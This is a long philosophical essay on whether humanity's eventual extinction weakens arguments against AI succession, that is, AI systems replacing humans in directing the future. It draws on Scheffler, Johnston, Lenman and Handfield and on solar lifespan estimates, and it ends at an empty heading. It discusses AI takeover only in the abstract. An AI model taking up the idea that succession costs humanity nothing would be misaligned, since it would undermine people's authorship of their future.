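# Humanity's eventual end and the case against AI succession

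## The objection that human history will end anyway

AI succession is an outcome in which AI systems replace humans in directing the future, whether or not any people survive. Some writers look forward to it, and others fear it, usually because they expect killing, suffering or subjection. A smaller group objects instead because they think the end of human history would be a loss in itself, or a loss to people alive today, whose lives and work depend on a human future they won't live to see. Such objections can be called arguments from continuing history.

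The eventual-end objection is a reply to such arguments. Human history has to end sooner or later, because species die out and stars burn out. An end through AI succession therefore adds no new loss and only brings forward one that was coming anyway. In steps:

1. Human history must end.
2. An end that must come is no worse for coming sooner.
3. AI succession changes nothing about the end of human history except its date.
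4. So the ending of human history gives no reason against AI succession.

The objection removes only one of several reasons to oppose AI succession, and a careful defender of it claims no more than that. A person who accepts its conclusion can still oppose succession because it would kill people, make them miserable, or break the law.

People can deny each of the three premises. They can deny premise 1 by doubting the physics or by counting whatever comes after *Homo sapiens* as a continuation of human history. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) approvingly quotes the economist Robin Hanson's claim that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". But anyone who believes this doesn't need the eventual-end objection, because on Hanson's view AI succession wouldn't end human history and there would be no loss to excuse.

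The objection depends mostly on premise 2, and the best argument for that premise is a dilemma. Either human history has to last for ever to have the value people claim for it, or it doesn't. If it does, it could never have had that value, because it will end. If it doesn't, a finite history is good enough, and the objector can ask why the history we already have isn't enough. This last step is the weakest, because something can be worth having without lasting for ever and still end too early, as a friendship can. A defender of continuing human history can therefore accept that a finite history is good enough, but then has to explain what more time would add.

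Premise 3 is false if AI succession changes how human history ends as well as when. An asteroid impact would not result from a human decision. AI succession could happen by human choice or against human wishes, and people might or might not survive it.

### The end of humanity and the end of authorship

"The end of human history" can mean that no human beings are left, or that human beings have lost authorship of their history and no longer direct its course together. Authorship can end while people are still alive, much as a family firm can pass to outsiders while the whole family is in good health.

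Ćirković's essay addresses a different question, but it argues that both friends and enemies of posthuman technology make the same biological mistake. They assume that a more advanced form of life must wipe out the older ones. Oxygen-breathing microbes did not wipe out the microbes that live without oxygen, and bacteria gained more places to live when cells with a nucleus evolved. So a world full of artificial minds might still have plenty of humans in it, and he adds that human values could survive even without human bodies. All of that may be right, but it would still leave authorship unprotected, because a form of life can thrive without deciding anything, as bacteria have for billions of years.

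A recent dispute in the AI industry illustrates how humans could give up some control over their future without dying out. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical commentary from 2026, discusses an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, about a view said to be common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The anonymous sourcing makes it hard to know how common the view is. Amodei, who runs the company, called it absurd to suggest that he wants to "surrender human free will" and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The dispute is about how much control humans would keep.

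The distinction matters for the numbered argument. Human authorship requires people, so whatever proves that the species must end proves that authorship must end too, but authorship could also end while people survive. Physics gives no reason to expect a long period in which people are alive and something else is in charge. AI succession without extinction would produce one, and premise 3 leaves it out. The objector can fairly answer that, for authorship alone, succession only changes the date, since authorship would have ended anyway when the last people died. That seems correct, but succession also adds a period in which people live under the successors' government. Someone has to judge whether those people's situation is good or bad, and the eventual death of the Sun doesn't help with that judgment.

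It is also unclear how much authorship of its history humanity has to lose. The commentary on Amodei objects that no one voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people, and that companies consult the public only on the details. If so, collective control of history is already patchy. It seems at least as natural to treat this as a reason to want more authorship as to conclude, as an objector might, that little would be lost in succession. The argument from continuing history requires only that humanity has some authorship, or a real chance of some.

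### What the objection is aimed at

Three families of argument fall under the heading of continuing history, and the objection bears on each a little differently.

One argument against AI succession is that much of what people do makes sense to them only because others will come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made this idea prominent with thought experiments about a world that ends soon after one's own death. The objector replies that if future generations are bound to run out, this source of meaning was always going to be lost.

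Another argument concerns unfinished projects, such as science or the slow effort to make institutions just. Their value seems to lie partly in reaching a result, and generations have worked on them without expecting to see it. The reply is that any project still unfinished when humanity dies out will stay that way, so stopping now only changes where it ends.

The last family of arguments treats humanity as worth preserving for its own sake, even if no one benefits, much as people think of a living language or an old forest. The objector points out that nobody can preserve humanity indefinitely, and some critics deny that it deserves preserving. The philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, attributes concern about a future without humans to arrogance or "misplaced sentimentalism".

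### Who makes the objection

People do make this objection, though usually only part of it at a time. Adam Kirsch's short 2023 book *The Revolt Against Humanity* describes two groups who expect and welcome a world without human beings. Radical environmentalists think the planet would be better off, and transhumanists want technology to carry intelligence beyond the human form. In "Humanity Does Not Strike Back", a review of the book in *The New Atlantis*, Charles T. Rubin reports that Kirsch finds their "logic of impermanence" "hard to refute", since so much scientific and religious belief already treats present-day humanity as a phase.

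Strictly, only premise 1 is hard to refute. Rubin complains that Kirsch's acceptance of humanity's replacement rests mostly on the mortality of the species. He answers that we don't take the mortality of individuals to justify suicide or homicide. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks premise 2 is obvious, because premise 2 applied to single lives would make murder harmless. But it doesn't settle the matter for humanity as a whole. A murdered woman loses years that she would have had, and the argument from continuing history has to establish, among other things, that a species or a history can lose something in that way.

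Kirsch himself doesn't seem convinced by premise 2. In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, published in The Atlantic, Kirsch (2023) accepts that humanity may be destined to disappear but says that almost everyone would want to postpone its end for as long as possible, just as individuals try to put off their own deaths. His book ends by hoping that "we" won't have the bad luck to belong to the last generation. Rubin finds this irresponsible because it is a wish that somebody else will live with the consequences. Kirsch's position may be more consistent than Rubin allows. A person can dread being among the last and still think that the date makes no difference from a standpoint outside every generation. The philosopher James Lenman has defended roughly this position.

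*Don't Cancel Humanity*, an essay that defends the special worth of human lives, presents the objection bluntly, in everyday language, through an imagined doubter who asks, "We'll disappear eventually anyway, right? So why worry about it?" Like most replies to this objection, the essay's begins by granting that our species isn't immortal.

A more philosophical version of the objection appears in writing about accelerationism, a movement that grew out of the work of the British philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes an artificial superintelligence even if it means human extinction. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) is a hostile report on an essay about Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. In the passage it quotes, Lê describes the aim as a critique of human narcissism, saying that we all die and that "none of our beliefs, values and ideals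 will ever truly survive". This argument assumes that only what survives forever can matter, which returns us to the first half of the dilemma above. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything Lê says about death and still have no reason to accept Land's conclusion.

### How long physics allows

Premise 1 is very firm for the Earth and probable for the universe as a whole, though how and when the universe would end involves a good deal of guesswork.

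The Sun gets roughly 10 per cent brighter every billion years, because as fusion turns the hydrogen in its core into helium, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds up the reactions. Astronomers don't seriously dispute this, but the effects on the Earth are harder to work out because two separate processes are involved. Warming speeds up the weathering of silicate rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air until too little remains for plants to grow. Warming also lifts more water vapour into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits the molecules and the hydrogen escapes into space, so the Earth eventually loses its oceans.

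James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated in *Life span of the biosphere* (1982) that plants would run out of carbon dioxide in about 100 million years. In *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992), Ken Caldeira and James Kasting included plants like maize, which need much less carbon dioxide, and estimated about 900 million years. The familiar figure of a billion years comes in large part from estimates like these.

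Several newer models predict that Earth will stay habitable for longer. Eric Wolf and Brian Toon's *Delayed onset of runaway and moist greenhouse climates for Earth* (2014) used a three-dimensional climate model and found the oceans safe for at least another 1.5 billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot's *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) estimated how long land plants will survive. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, as recent measurements suggest, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and for a while reverses. Land plants then last up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, and die from heat rather than from lack of carbon dioxide.

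One recent estimate is still close to the older date. In *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021), Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard calculated that oxygen-rich air will last about 1.1 billion years, because plants will decline and stop replacing the oxygen. Their estimate depends heavily on a carbon dioxide shortage that Graham and colleagues think may not happen when expected, so it could change too. One to two billion years seems a fair range. Most of the spread comes from how clouds and rock weathering are modelled, and no plausible correction to either would remove the limit.

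People might be able to keep the Earth habitable for longer. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, in *Astronomical engineering* (2001), worked out how repeated close passes by a large asteroid could transfer energy from Jupiter to the Earth and widen the Earth's orbit as the Sun brightens. The mechanics are sound, but whether anyone could do it, and keep doing it for a billion years without an accident, is pure speculation.

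The Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in about five billion years and then swell into a red giant. In *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (2008), Klaus-Peter Schröder and Robert Smith estimated that it will reach its greatest size in about 7.6 billion years and concluded that it will swallow the Earth. That outcome is somewhat uncertain, because the Sun will lose mass as it swells and the planets will drift outward. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because the Earth's surface will have been sterile for billions of years by then.

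Survival past that point means living around other stars. Kirsch writes that no organic life form, even an enhanced one, will ever be durable enough for interstellar travel. Ćirković replies that Kirsch offers no argument for this and ignores a technical literature that runs from 1989 to 2023. Both have a point, since the literature exists but nobody has yet come close to doing what it describes. The Voyager 1 probe, at 17 kilometres a second, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

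For anyone who did make the crossing, the next limit is that galaxies will run out of the cold gas they make stars from. Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimated in *A dying universe* (1997) that ordinary star formation will have ended by about 100 trillion years from now. The smallest red dwarfs, which burn their fuel slowest, last for more than ten trillion years each. The general picture is well supported, but the date for the end of star formation is accurate to within a factor of ten or so at best.

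Recent work on dark energy complicates what comes after. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and in the simplest theory its density never changes. In March 2025 the collaboration that runs the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported that its map, combined with other data, fits better if dark energy has been weakening. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team added. Physicists normally want five to claim a discovery, and the dependence on the catalogue is another reason for caution.

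If dark energy really is weakening, the far future is uncertain again. Luu, Qiu and Tye, in *The Lifespan of Our Universe* (2025), fitted one model of weakening dark energy to data of this kind and found that the universe would stop expanding, then contract and collapse about 20 billion years from now. That is thousands of times sooner than star formation would otherwise end. In other models that fit the same data, the universe expands forever. None of these models changes the one or two billion years that the Earth has left.

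Whether human history must end also depends partly on dark energy. Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that in an ever-expanding universe living things could survive forever on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that this strategy fails, and that constant dark energy makes matters worse by putting most of the universe's resources permanently out of reach. Most readers would probably side with Krauss and Starkman, but nobody can test the physics in dispute. The objection doesn't require certainty, though, since it would be nearly as strong if an end were only very probable.

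### Three hundred thousand years against a billion

The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Set that against the older and more cautious figure for the Earth:

300,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

If people lasted as long as the planet allowed, the species' past would be about 0.03 per cent of its total lifespan. If that lifespan were scaled to a human life of eighty years, humanity would now be nine days old. Recorded history, which The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* puts at 5,000 years, would have lasted about three and a half hours. The same essay puts the age of the species at 200,000 years instead of 300,000, which lowers the share to 0.02 per cent, and the newer estimates for land plants lower it further. On any of these figures, humanity would still be near the start of its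 possible lifespan.

A billion years is an upper limit, however, not a forecast. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* argues by induction that humans will go extinct. Families of living things have always died out, at an estimated background rate of two to four per million years, and mass extinctions have wiped out many more. Palaeontologists often put the typical lifetime of a mammal species at around a million years. By that measure, humanity is nearly a third of the way through its lifetime, and an end this century would still deprive it of about 700,000 years, more than twice as long as it has existed.

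The objection tends to run together two kinds of evidence that support premise 1 in different ways. Fossils suggest that humanity might end fairly soon on a geological scale, but they show what usually happens to species that cannot track asteroids or make vaccines, not what must happen to humans. The evidence from the stars does show that humanity must end, but only on a scale of a billion years or more. So "it has to end anyway" is true on that scale, but the evidence doesn't support it as a claim about the next few thousand years.

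None of this refutes premise 2. If the date of a certain end makes no difference, then a billion years makes no more difference than a week. But the figures undermine the comparison that gives the premise much of its appeal, between humanity and a patient close to death, who loses little by dying early. A child in its second week would be a better comparison. An objector can reply that a species, unlike a child, is not someone who can lose a life. This is a serious reply. To answer it, the defender of continuing history has to show what the people alive now, or anyone else, would lose if later generations never came.

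## Alvy Singer's homework: does a distant end make present effort pointless?

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), nine-year-old Alvy Singer has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding. He tells a doctor that it will one day break apart and everything will end, so there is no point. His mother tells him that Brooklyn is not expanding. The doctor says that the end is billions of years away and that people have to try to enjoy themselves while they're here.

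The scene raises a problem for anyone who thinks that people alive now would lose something if later generations never came. On the best-known account of that loss, much of what people do today would become pointless. But there will be a last generation whatever anyone does. If having no successors makes effort pointless, the certainty that humanity will eventually end might do the same, and then Alvy is right to stop doing his homework. The eventual-end objector could add that an early end takes nothing from people whose efforts were already pointless.

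### Scheffler's two scenarios

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would be unconcerned just because they won't be there to see it, and few would calculate whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all cruelty. Most would feel something like grief, and many would lose interest in some of what they now do.

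Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in treating many people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid would have much less reason to go to work. He expects the same to be true of much political reform and environmental protection. He also expects people to be less keen to have children, since the children would die no later than thirty days after the parent.

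The asteroid kills everyone you love, and grief over that could account for most of the reaction. So Scheffler turns to a second scenario, from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. No disaster cuts lives short, but people grow old with no younger generation to follow them. Suicides increase, people become listless, and they lose interest even in sex, so the government opens porn shops in the hope that fertility will return.

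Scheffler assumes only the weaker claim that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them, and care less about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that other people go on living after one's own death. Some things would matter as much or as little as before. People would still want relief from severe pain, friendship would probably still matter, and putting a hotel on a Monopoly square would still be pointless.

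Scheffler more or less admits that the evidence for the conjecture consists of one novel and some informed guessing. He considers two less interesting explanations of why the infertile world seems so terrible, and his replies to both are also guesses. The first explanation is that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. He replies that the prospect would still seem catastrophic if robots could nurse them in comfort. The second is that the shock comes from disappointed expectations, and that people who grew up knowing they were the last would take it as calmly as everyone now takes their own mortality. He finds this hard to believe and suspects that they would lack confidence from the start.

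The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a related doubt, that a painter could find making a marvellous picture enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Roman Altshuler defends Scheffler by picturing Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death. Altshuler doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time writing replies to Scheffler. He may be right, but the island has no readers, so the example is better evidence that such work needs an audience than that it needs a future one. Scheffler's conjecture seems very likely for work like cancer research, likely enough for some scholarship and art, and doubtful for food and music.

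Even if the conjecture is right about how people would react, they might be wrong to react that way. Scheffler imagines that people in the infertile world could take a drug that made them falsely believe humanity had a future. He expects they would think this a poor substitute for a real future, which suggests they think the value of their work depends on the future itself and not only on their belief in it. He accepts that they could be mistaken about this. He finds that implausible for cancer research, but he is less certain about a historian who loses faith in his planned study of Bulgarian military history.

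### Why a far-off end seems funny

Scheffler, who mentions Alvy, takes it as a fact that the distant end of humanity leaves almost everyone unmoved, apart from occasional gloom. People seem to need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths, but they don't insist that it survive for ever. He isn't sure that they have a reason for this. He guesses that nobody knows how to think with ideas like "billions of years", because people judge what matters on a far smaller scale and are baffled when they try to put the two together. In the NPR interview *A Philosopher's 'Afterlife'*, he said that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end in ten or twenty years, and that the difference in people's reactions was an interesting question.

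People's inability to take in the end of the universe might explain why they stay calm about it, but it doesn't justify their calm. If that inability is the only reason they stay calm, then a child who could take it in would have a good reason to neglect his homework. An eventual-end objector would welcome that conclusion.

A point Altshuler makes for another purpose gives a better reason to be calm. Scheffler observes that the thought of their own deaths doesn't stop people from pursuing their projects, whereas the thought of human extinction would. Altshuler replies that this compares a death that will come eventually with an extinction that will come soon. People who learn they are about to die do abandon many of their projects, because they chose those projects with a rough sense of how much time they had.

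The same reasoning applies to Alvy. A woman has no reason to give up a ten-year plan just because she will die someday, though she would have an excellent one if she had six months to live. Cancer research needs decades, and possibly a century or two, so it is unaffected if the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. To see this, we only have to know that a billion years is longer than the work will take, even if we can't imagine that much time.

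That resolves Alvy's worry about projects that need a certain amount of time, but not the worry that a human life has a point only if the lives after it have one too, because no amount of time would satisfy that condition.

### Johnston's Ponzi argument

The philosopher Mark Johnston presses this worry in his review of the published lectures for Boston Review. He starts from Scheffler's claim that humanity must have a future if things are to matter now, and he points out that some futures would be no help. Humanity might survive as Mafia-like families at war across the galaxy, or as docile food for aliens, or as a species that does nothing except appear on reality shows. Johnston finds the thought of a future without any worthwhile lives as demoralising as the thought of no future, and sometimes more so. So he thinks that anyone whom Scheffler's scenarios persuade should accept a stronger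 claim, that lives now have value only if later lives with value follow them. Then he argues backwards:

1. A life has value only if later lives that have value follow it.
2. Human history will end, so some generation will be the last.
3. No lives follow those of the last generation, so its lives have no value.
4. The only lives that follow those of the generation before it are the lives of the last generation, which have no value. So the lives of the generation before it have no value either.
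5. The same reasoning applies to the generation before that, and so on back to the first human beings.
6. So no human life has ever had any value.

Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and so collapses when new investors stop arriving. He had heard a version of it at a dinner party, where a mother announced that nobody can flourish unless they have children who flourish. By her standard, the last people can't flourish, because they will have no children. It follows that their parents can't flourish either, and so on back through every generation.

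The argument applies equally to ten generations or a million. An endless history would avoid the collapse but wouldn't help much. If each generation's value depends on a later generation having value, every generation in an endless line could have value. But that dependence is also consistent with none of them having it, since each could lack value because all the later ones do.

Johnston takes the absurd conclusion as proof that premise 1 is false, which seems right. An objector could instead accept the conclusion and side with Alvy. But the eventual-end objection is supposed to show that the date of the end doesn't matter but that ordinary things still do, such as whether AI systems kill people or make them miserable. Someone who thinks that no life has any value can't consistently say that those things matter.

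### A requirement that doesn't collapse

Now suppose a generation needs only three more generations to exist after it, whatever their lives are like. In a history of 1,000 generations, only the last three fail this requirement. Their failure doesn't spread to earlier generations, because generation 997 needs its three successors to exist but doesn't need them to meet the requirement themselves.

| What a generation needs | Which of 1,000 generations fail |
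|---|---|
| One later generation whose lives have value | All of them |
| Three later generations whose lives have value | All of them |
| Three later generations, whatever their lives are like | The last three |
| An endless line of later generations | All of them |

To stop the regress, the requirement must be finite, and it must not make one generation's success depend on a later generation's success in the same respect. Even a small number isn't enough if that dependence remains.

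However, bare existence is too weak, as Johnston's example of docile alien food shows. In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen (2014) takes a position in between. He holds that people's activities have a "meaning horizon" that extends for some generations after them, and that what matters is making a positive difference to the lives of those generations, whether or not they flourish. A chemist who leaves the last generation a better painkiller does them some good, even if their lives lack a great deal because nobody comes after them. Kauppinen can therefore say that the chemist's work was worthwhile without first deciding whether the last generation's lives were.

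Kauppinen's view also deals fairly well with Johnston's unpleasant futures. If nothing anyone does now could help people farmed by aliens for food, then on his view that future gives present work no point. If someone could make those people's lives a little less awful, the work would have some point, and any horror we still felt at that future would be pity for them.

But a finite horizon may be just a convenient way out of the regress. Kauppinen says only "some" generations, and choosing three rather than two or thirty is arbitrary.

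The best defence is that the horizon comes from what people value, which is making a difference. A vaccine may take twenty years to develop and then protect people for a century. A new school may serve the grandchildren of its first pupils. Beyond that, a person's influence usually becomes so mixed up with everyone else's that nobody could say whether it helped. On this account the horizon has no single correct length, because each activity has its own reach. As the end comes nearer, more activities lose their point, beginning with the slowest. Generation 998 might lose a little and the last generation a lot. The boundary is vague, but people manage with other vague boundaries, such as the one between day and evening.

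The drawback of this defence is that the horizon now depends on what people are trying to do, and people differ. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, quotes two extremes. William Faulkner said that a writer wants to make something that people will still feel a thousand years later. The economist Lester Thurow said he had concluded that he didn't care what happens in a thousand years. Faulkner's horizon would be about forty generations, and Thurow's might be one or none. So it is better to treat the requirement as a description of what many people stand to lose, since it can't be a condition that every worthwhile life has to meet. Cholbi argues that even people without the attitudes that Scheffler describes would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues, so Thurow may have reasons to hope for this that don't come from his own plans.

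Effort is harder to justify this way when its purpose is to hand something on. If the only good in keeping up a tradition were that the next keepers could keep it up, the last keepers would get nothing from it, so there would be no point in handing it to them, and so on back through every generation. The keepers must therefore get something from the tradition while they have it. A language is worth teaching to children because they will argue and joke in it, even if they turn out to be its last speakers.

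With these adjustments the finite requirement seems principled enough, and it preserves a good part of the argument from continuing history. People who face an end within a generation or two lose something that people far from the end keep. If AI succession removed humanity this century, people alive now would be among those who lose it. But the objector can point out that some generations have to be last. If the requirement is three later generations, the last three generations fail to meet it whether history runs to 100 generations or 1,000. The requirement explains why nobody would want to be in one of those three, but it gives the other generations no reason to think an early end is worse than a late one.

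### Replies that deny the dependence

Johnston doesn't think people need even a finite horizon. Eating, moving about, conversation, making love, raising children, music and stories all bring a joy that is a proper response to the activity itself and doesn't depend on anything later. People can also help others in distress now and be thankful for what they have already had. He thinks even the last generation might feel such thankfulness, though the horror of their situation would mute it. If human life has gone well enough by then, any further future would be "a well-earned bonus".

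Kauppinen doubts that this is enough. Scheffler would doubt it too. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might not be as rewarding in a world without a future, because people's idea of a good life may assume that the life has a place in a longer human story. This may well be true of people's moods, but it is harder to believe that the meal would really be worth less.

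If Johnston is right, an early end wouldn't make present lives worthless, and defenders of continuing history shouldn't claim that it would. But Johnston accepts that many long-term plans presuppose a human future, and those plans would still fail if humanity ended early. And even if a human future is only a bonus, it is worth having, so losing it would be a loss to somebody, though it is unclear to whom.

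Trisel objects to the standard by which people call their efforts pointless. He thinks they often include a wish for permanence in it without noticing. Leo Tolstoy at first judged his life by whether he was making progress, but later decided that his deeds were worthless because people would forget them. According to Trisel, Tolstoy had raised his standard to one that no one could meet, without discovering anything new about his deeds. Trisel compares the wish for an everlasting legacy to trying to jump to the moon. People don't grieve over failing to reach the moon, and he thinks they should give up the wish for an everlasting legacy just as calmly.

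Trisel illustrates the danger of such standards with a girl screaming in pain at the bottom of a well. Her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and says that helping her is pointless. Anyone else there would look at him with disgust and pull her out. This is a good example against Alvy, but Scheffler would agree with it, since relief from pain is one of his own exceptions, and it doesn't settle anything about cancer research. Trisel also describes researchers developing a vaccine that only later generations could finish, and he grants that they might well think their work wasted if nobody could carry it on.

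He also argues that achievements are events, and nothing can undo an event. After the last person dies, it will still be true that people wrote the books and cured the diseases. That is some comfort, but the same argument applies to failures, so if the researchers never finish their vaccine, that will always be true too.

Trisel goes too far in concluding that once people stop judging their work by how long it lasts, it won't matter whether humanity persists for a long time. Wanting one's work to last forever is like wanting to jump to the moon, but wanting one's grandchildren to grow up is a modest hope, and most of the argument from continuing history needs only hopes of that kind. Trisel suspects that the wish for a long human future is mostly a wish for admiration. To test this, he imagines future people who despise everything we made, destroy it, and take credit for our medicines, and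 he expects that we would no longer care how long they lasted. Some people might not, but plenty of parents have wanted a long life for children who despised them.

Bertrand Russell did not conclude that life is pointless, as Trisel notes. He is often cast as a spokesman for despair because he wrote in 1903 that everything humanity has achieved will end up beneath "the debris of a universe in ruins". But in his 1927 lecture *Why I Am Not a Christian* he said that nobody really worries much about what will happen millions of years from now, and that those who think they do may only have bad digestion. Scheffler makes the same observation more sympathetically. Russell's remark does not settle whether people ought to worry.

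Thomas Nagel argues in his 1971 essay "The Absurd" that a distant end doesn't make present effort pointless. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. He adds that it wouldn't help if our actions did matter in a million years. If their mattering now isn't enough to give them a point, it is hard to see how their mattering later could. Chains of justification end within ordinary life, and a person with a headache needs no further reason to take an aspirin.

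Nagel doesn't think this removes all sense of absurdity. He traces that sense to people's ability to step back from their lives and see their deepest concerns as arbitrary while still caring about them. They could do that in an endless universe as easily as in this one, and a life that is absurd when it lasts seventy years would be no less absurd if it lasted forever. So Alvy might still have a reason to feel uneasy, but it would have nothing to do with the expansion of the universe.

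Nagel's reply barely affects the argument from continuing history. He says only that if distance in time cancels importance, it does so in both directions, so someone who denies that distance cancels importance can still care about people who will live a million years from now. The reply does more damage to the eventual-end objection, which gets much of its appeal from imagining that we look back after everything is over, when it will make no difference whether humanity lasted a thousand years or a billion. That may be true from that later point of view, but people have to decide what to do now, and Nagel's argument gives them no reason to prefer the later view.

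## The last generation: does it matter when the end comes?

James Lenman built the most careful version of the eventual-end objection on the thought that postponing the end of human history only changes which people suffer for having no successors. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) wrote that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when the misfortune comes, given that it must come eventually. Taking an impersonal standpoint means ignoring which generation one belongs to.

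Lenman accepts that people may care about when humanity ends. He compares their dismay at imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned on children and learn that they can't have any. People want successors who will think about them and their work, and he regards this wish as an ordinary, even admirable, part of an ethical life. But it would be pathological to have children whatever awaited them, and people who foresee great suffering for their successors should be ready to give up the wish. Such reasons for caring are partial because they depend on a person's own ties and projects.

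Trisel doubts that people need successors as much as they think, and finds Lenman's impersonal claim convincing. Others accept that people need successors but reject Lenman's claim.

### Who counts the extra lives

Suppose that each generation's lives are worth 10, and that being the last generation costs 4.

| Generations in the history | Total | Average per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × 10 − 4 = 96 | 9.6 |
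| 1,000 | 1,000 × 10 − 4 = 9,996 | 9.996 |

Each total includes the last generation's loss exactly once, so the loss cancels when we compare the totals. The gap of 9,900 comes from 990 extra generations at 10 each. Someone who prefers the longer history because of these totals therefore prefers it only for the extra lives.

Total utilitarians count those lives, because they think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. For them, an early end is a loss far greater than the 4, and premise 2 of the objection, that an inevitable end is no worse for coming sooner, is plainly false. But counting every added life has the unwelcome implication that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some vastly larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Owen Clifton makes a related complaint in the abstract of a paper that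 Queen's University announced. He argues that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so utilitarians can't explain why losing a utopian future would matter terribly and losing a dystopian one would not.

For people who judge by the average, the difference is much smaller: the longer history is better by about 0.4, and only because the loss from being last is spread over more generations. Going from 1,000 generations to 10,000 would add less than 0.004. After the first few hundred generations, people who take this view have almost no reason to care when humanity ends.

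Many philosophers and many other people think the extra lives don't count. Their slogan, which Clifton also cites, is that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to make happy people. On this view, nobody is worse off for never having existed, so adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that a debate between people who favour having children and people who oppose it leaves out a third position, that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. She also notes that people who think extinction makes things worse when nobody would suffer from humanity's survival find it hard to deny that it does so when many people would.

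Lenman's impersonal conclusion seems to depend on the neutral view, or something close to it, because anyone who counts the 9,900 has an impersonal reason to want the end to come later.

### Later extinction as the alternative

In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that because humanity can't go on for ever, people ought to compare extinction with extinction at a later time.

Handfield takes the comparison from the standard explanation of why death harms people. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we aren't there to experience it. The reply, called the deprivation account, is that death harms a person by depriving her of a better life than the one she got. This is why murder harms a victim who would have died one day anyway. By the same reasoning, somebody who dies at the end of the best life open to her may have lost nothing. If the account applies to a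 species, an early extinction is bad only if the extra time would have been good in some way.

The loss from AI succession should be measured against a history in which nothing of the kind happens, and that history might be very long. Somebody could argue instead that little is ever lost, because if a cause hadn't ended humanity this year, it would have done so soon afterwards. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, answers with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A young person steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. It would be absurd to measure her loss by imagining that the bus hit her slightly less hard and she died of her injuries a few weeks later. McMahan proposes that we imagine the cause away completely and keep the rest of her past as it was.

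Mogensen admits that this works less well for a long illness, because we can't imagine the illness away without also changing the past. A succession that followed decades of growing dependence on machines would be more like the illness than the bus, so it would be much harder to say how history would otherwise have gone.

The account also needs someone to be deprived. Handfield doubts that humanity as a whole can be, and he quotes Lenman's reason. The present is the childhood of the species if people go on for countless millennia and its old age if they vanish tomorrow, and nothing about the present settles which. A child who dies misses stages of life that belong to a human being, but a species has no such stages unless history has a goal, and Lenman supposes that few people now believe it has one. This weakens the comparison between humanity and a child in its second week. People could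 use the billion years the Earth has left, but astronomy gives no reason to think humanity is owed them.

Handfield also considers whether a long history could be better just for being long. He finds some appeal in the idea for a single person. Haydn's long life might seem better than Mozart's short one, even if the two held equal goods. Handfield then imagines two human species, one with about the population of New York that dies out quickly, and another with about the population of Swindon, an English town, that lasts far longer. Every life in the first has an equally good counterpart in the second. He sees no reason to prefer either history, though he admits it is hard to argue about such values without assuming the answer.

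He is right that this result is hard to argue with, and it applies to total utilitarians too. If each generation were ten times as large, 100 generations would produce the same total of 10,000 as 1,000 smaller ones. The only difference would be the harm of the end, which would be 40 instead of 4 because ten times as many people would be alive for it. Time matters to total utilitarians only because it makes room for more lives.

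Handfield doubts that works of art give a reason to delay the end, apart from anyone's enjoyment of them. He supposes that a meteorite is going to kill everyone, and that the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some years afterwards if one person first suffered a painful kick in the shins. He can't believe that saving the paintings, with nobody left to see them, would be worth the kick. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that other philosophers look for value in humanity itself. Handfield discusses a related idea, G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing they already have even if they could swap it for something better. He neither defends nor attacks it, but says that strong enough reasons could outweigh it. His point leaves Cohen's reason intact in ordinary times, when nothing so strong opposes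 it.

### A reason to delay that nobody can oppose

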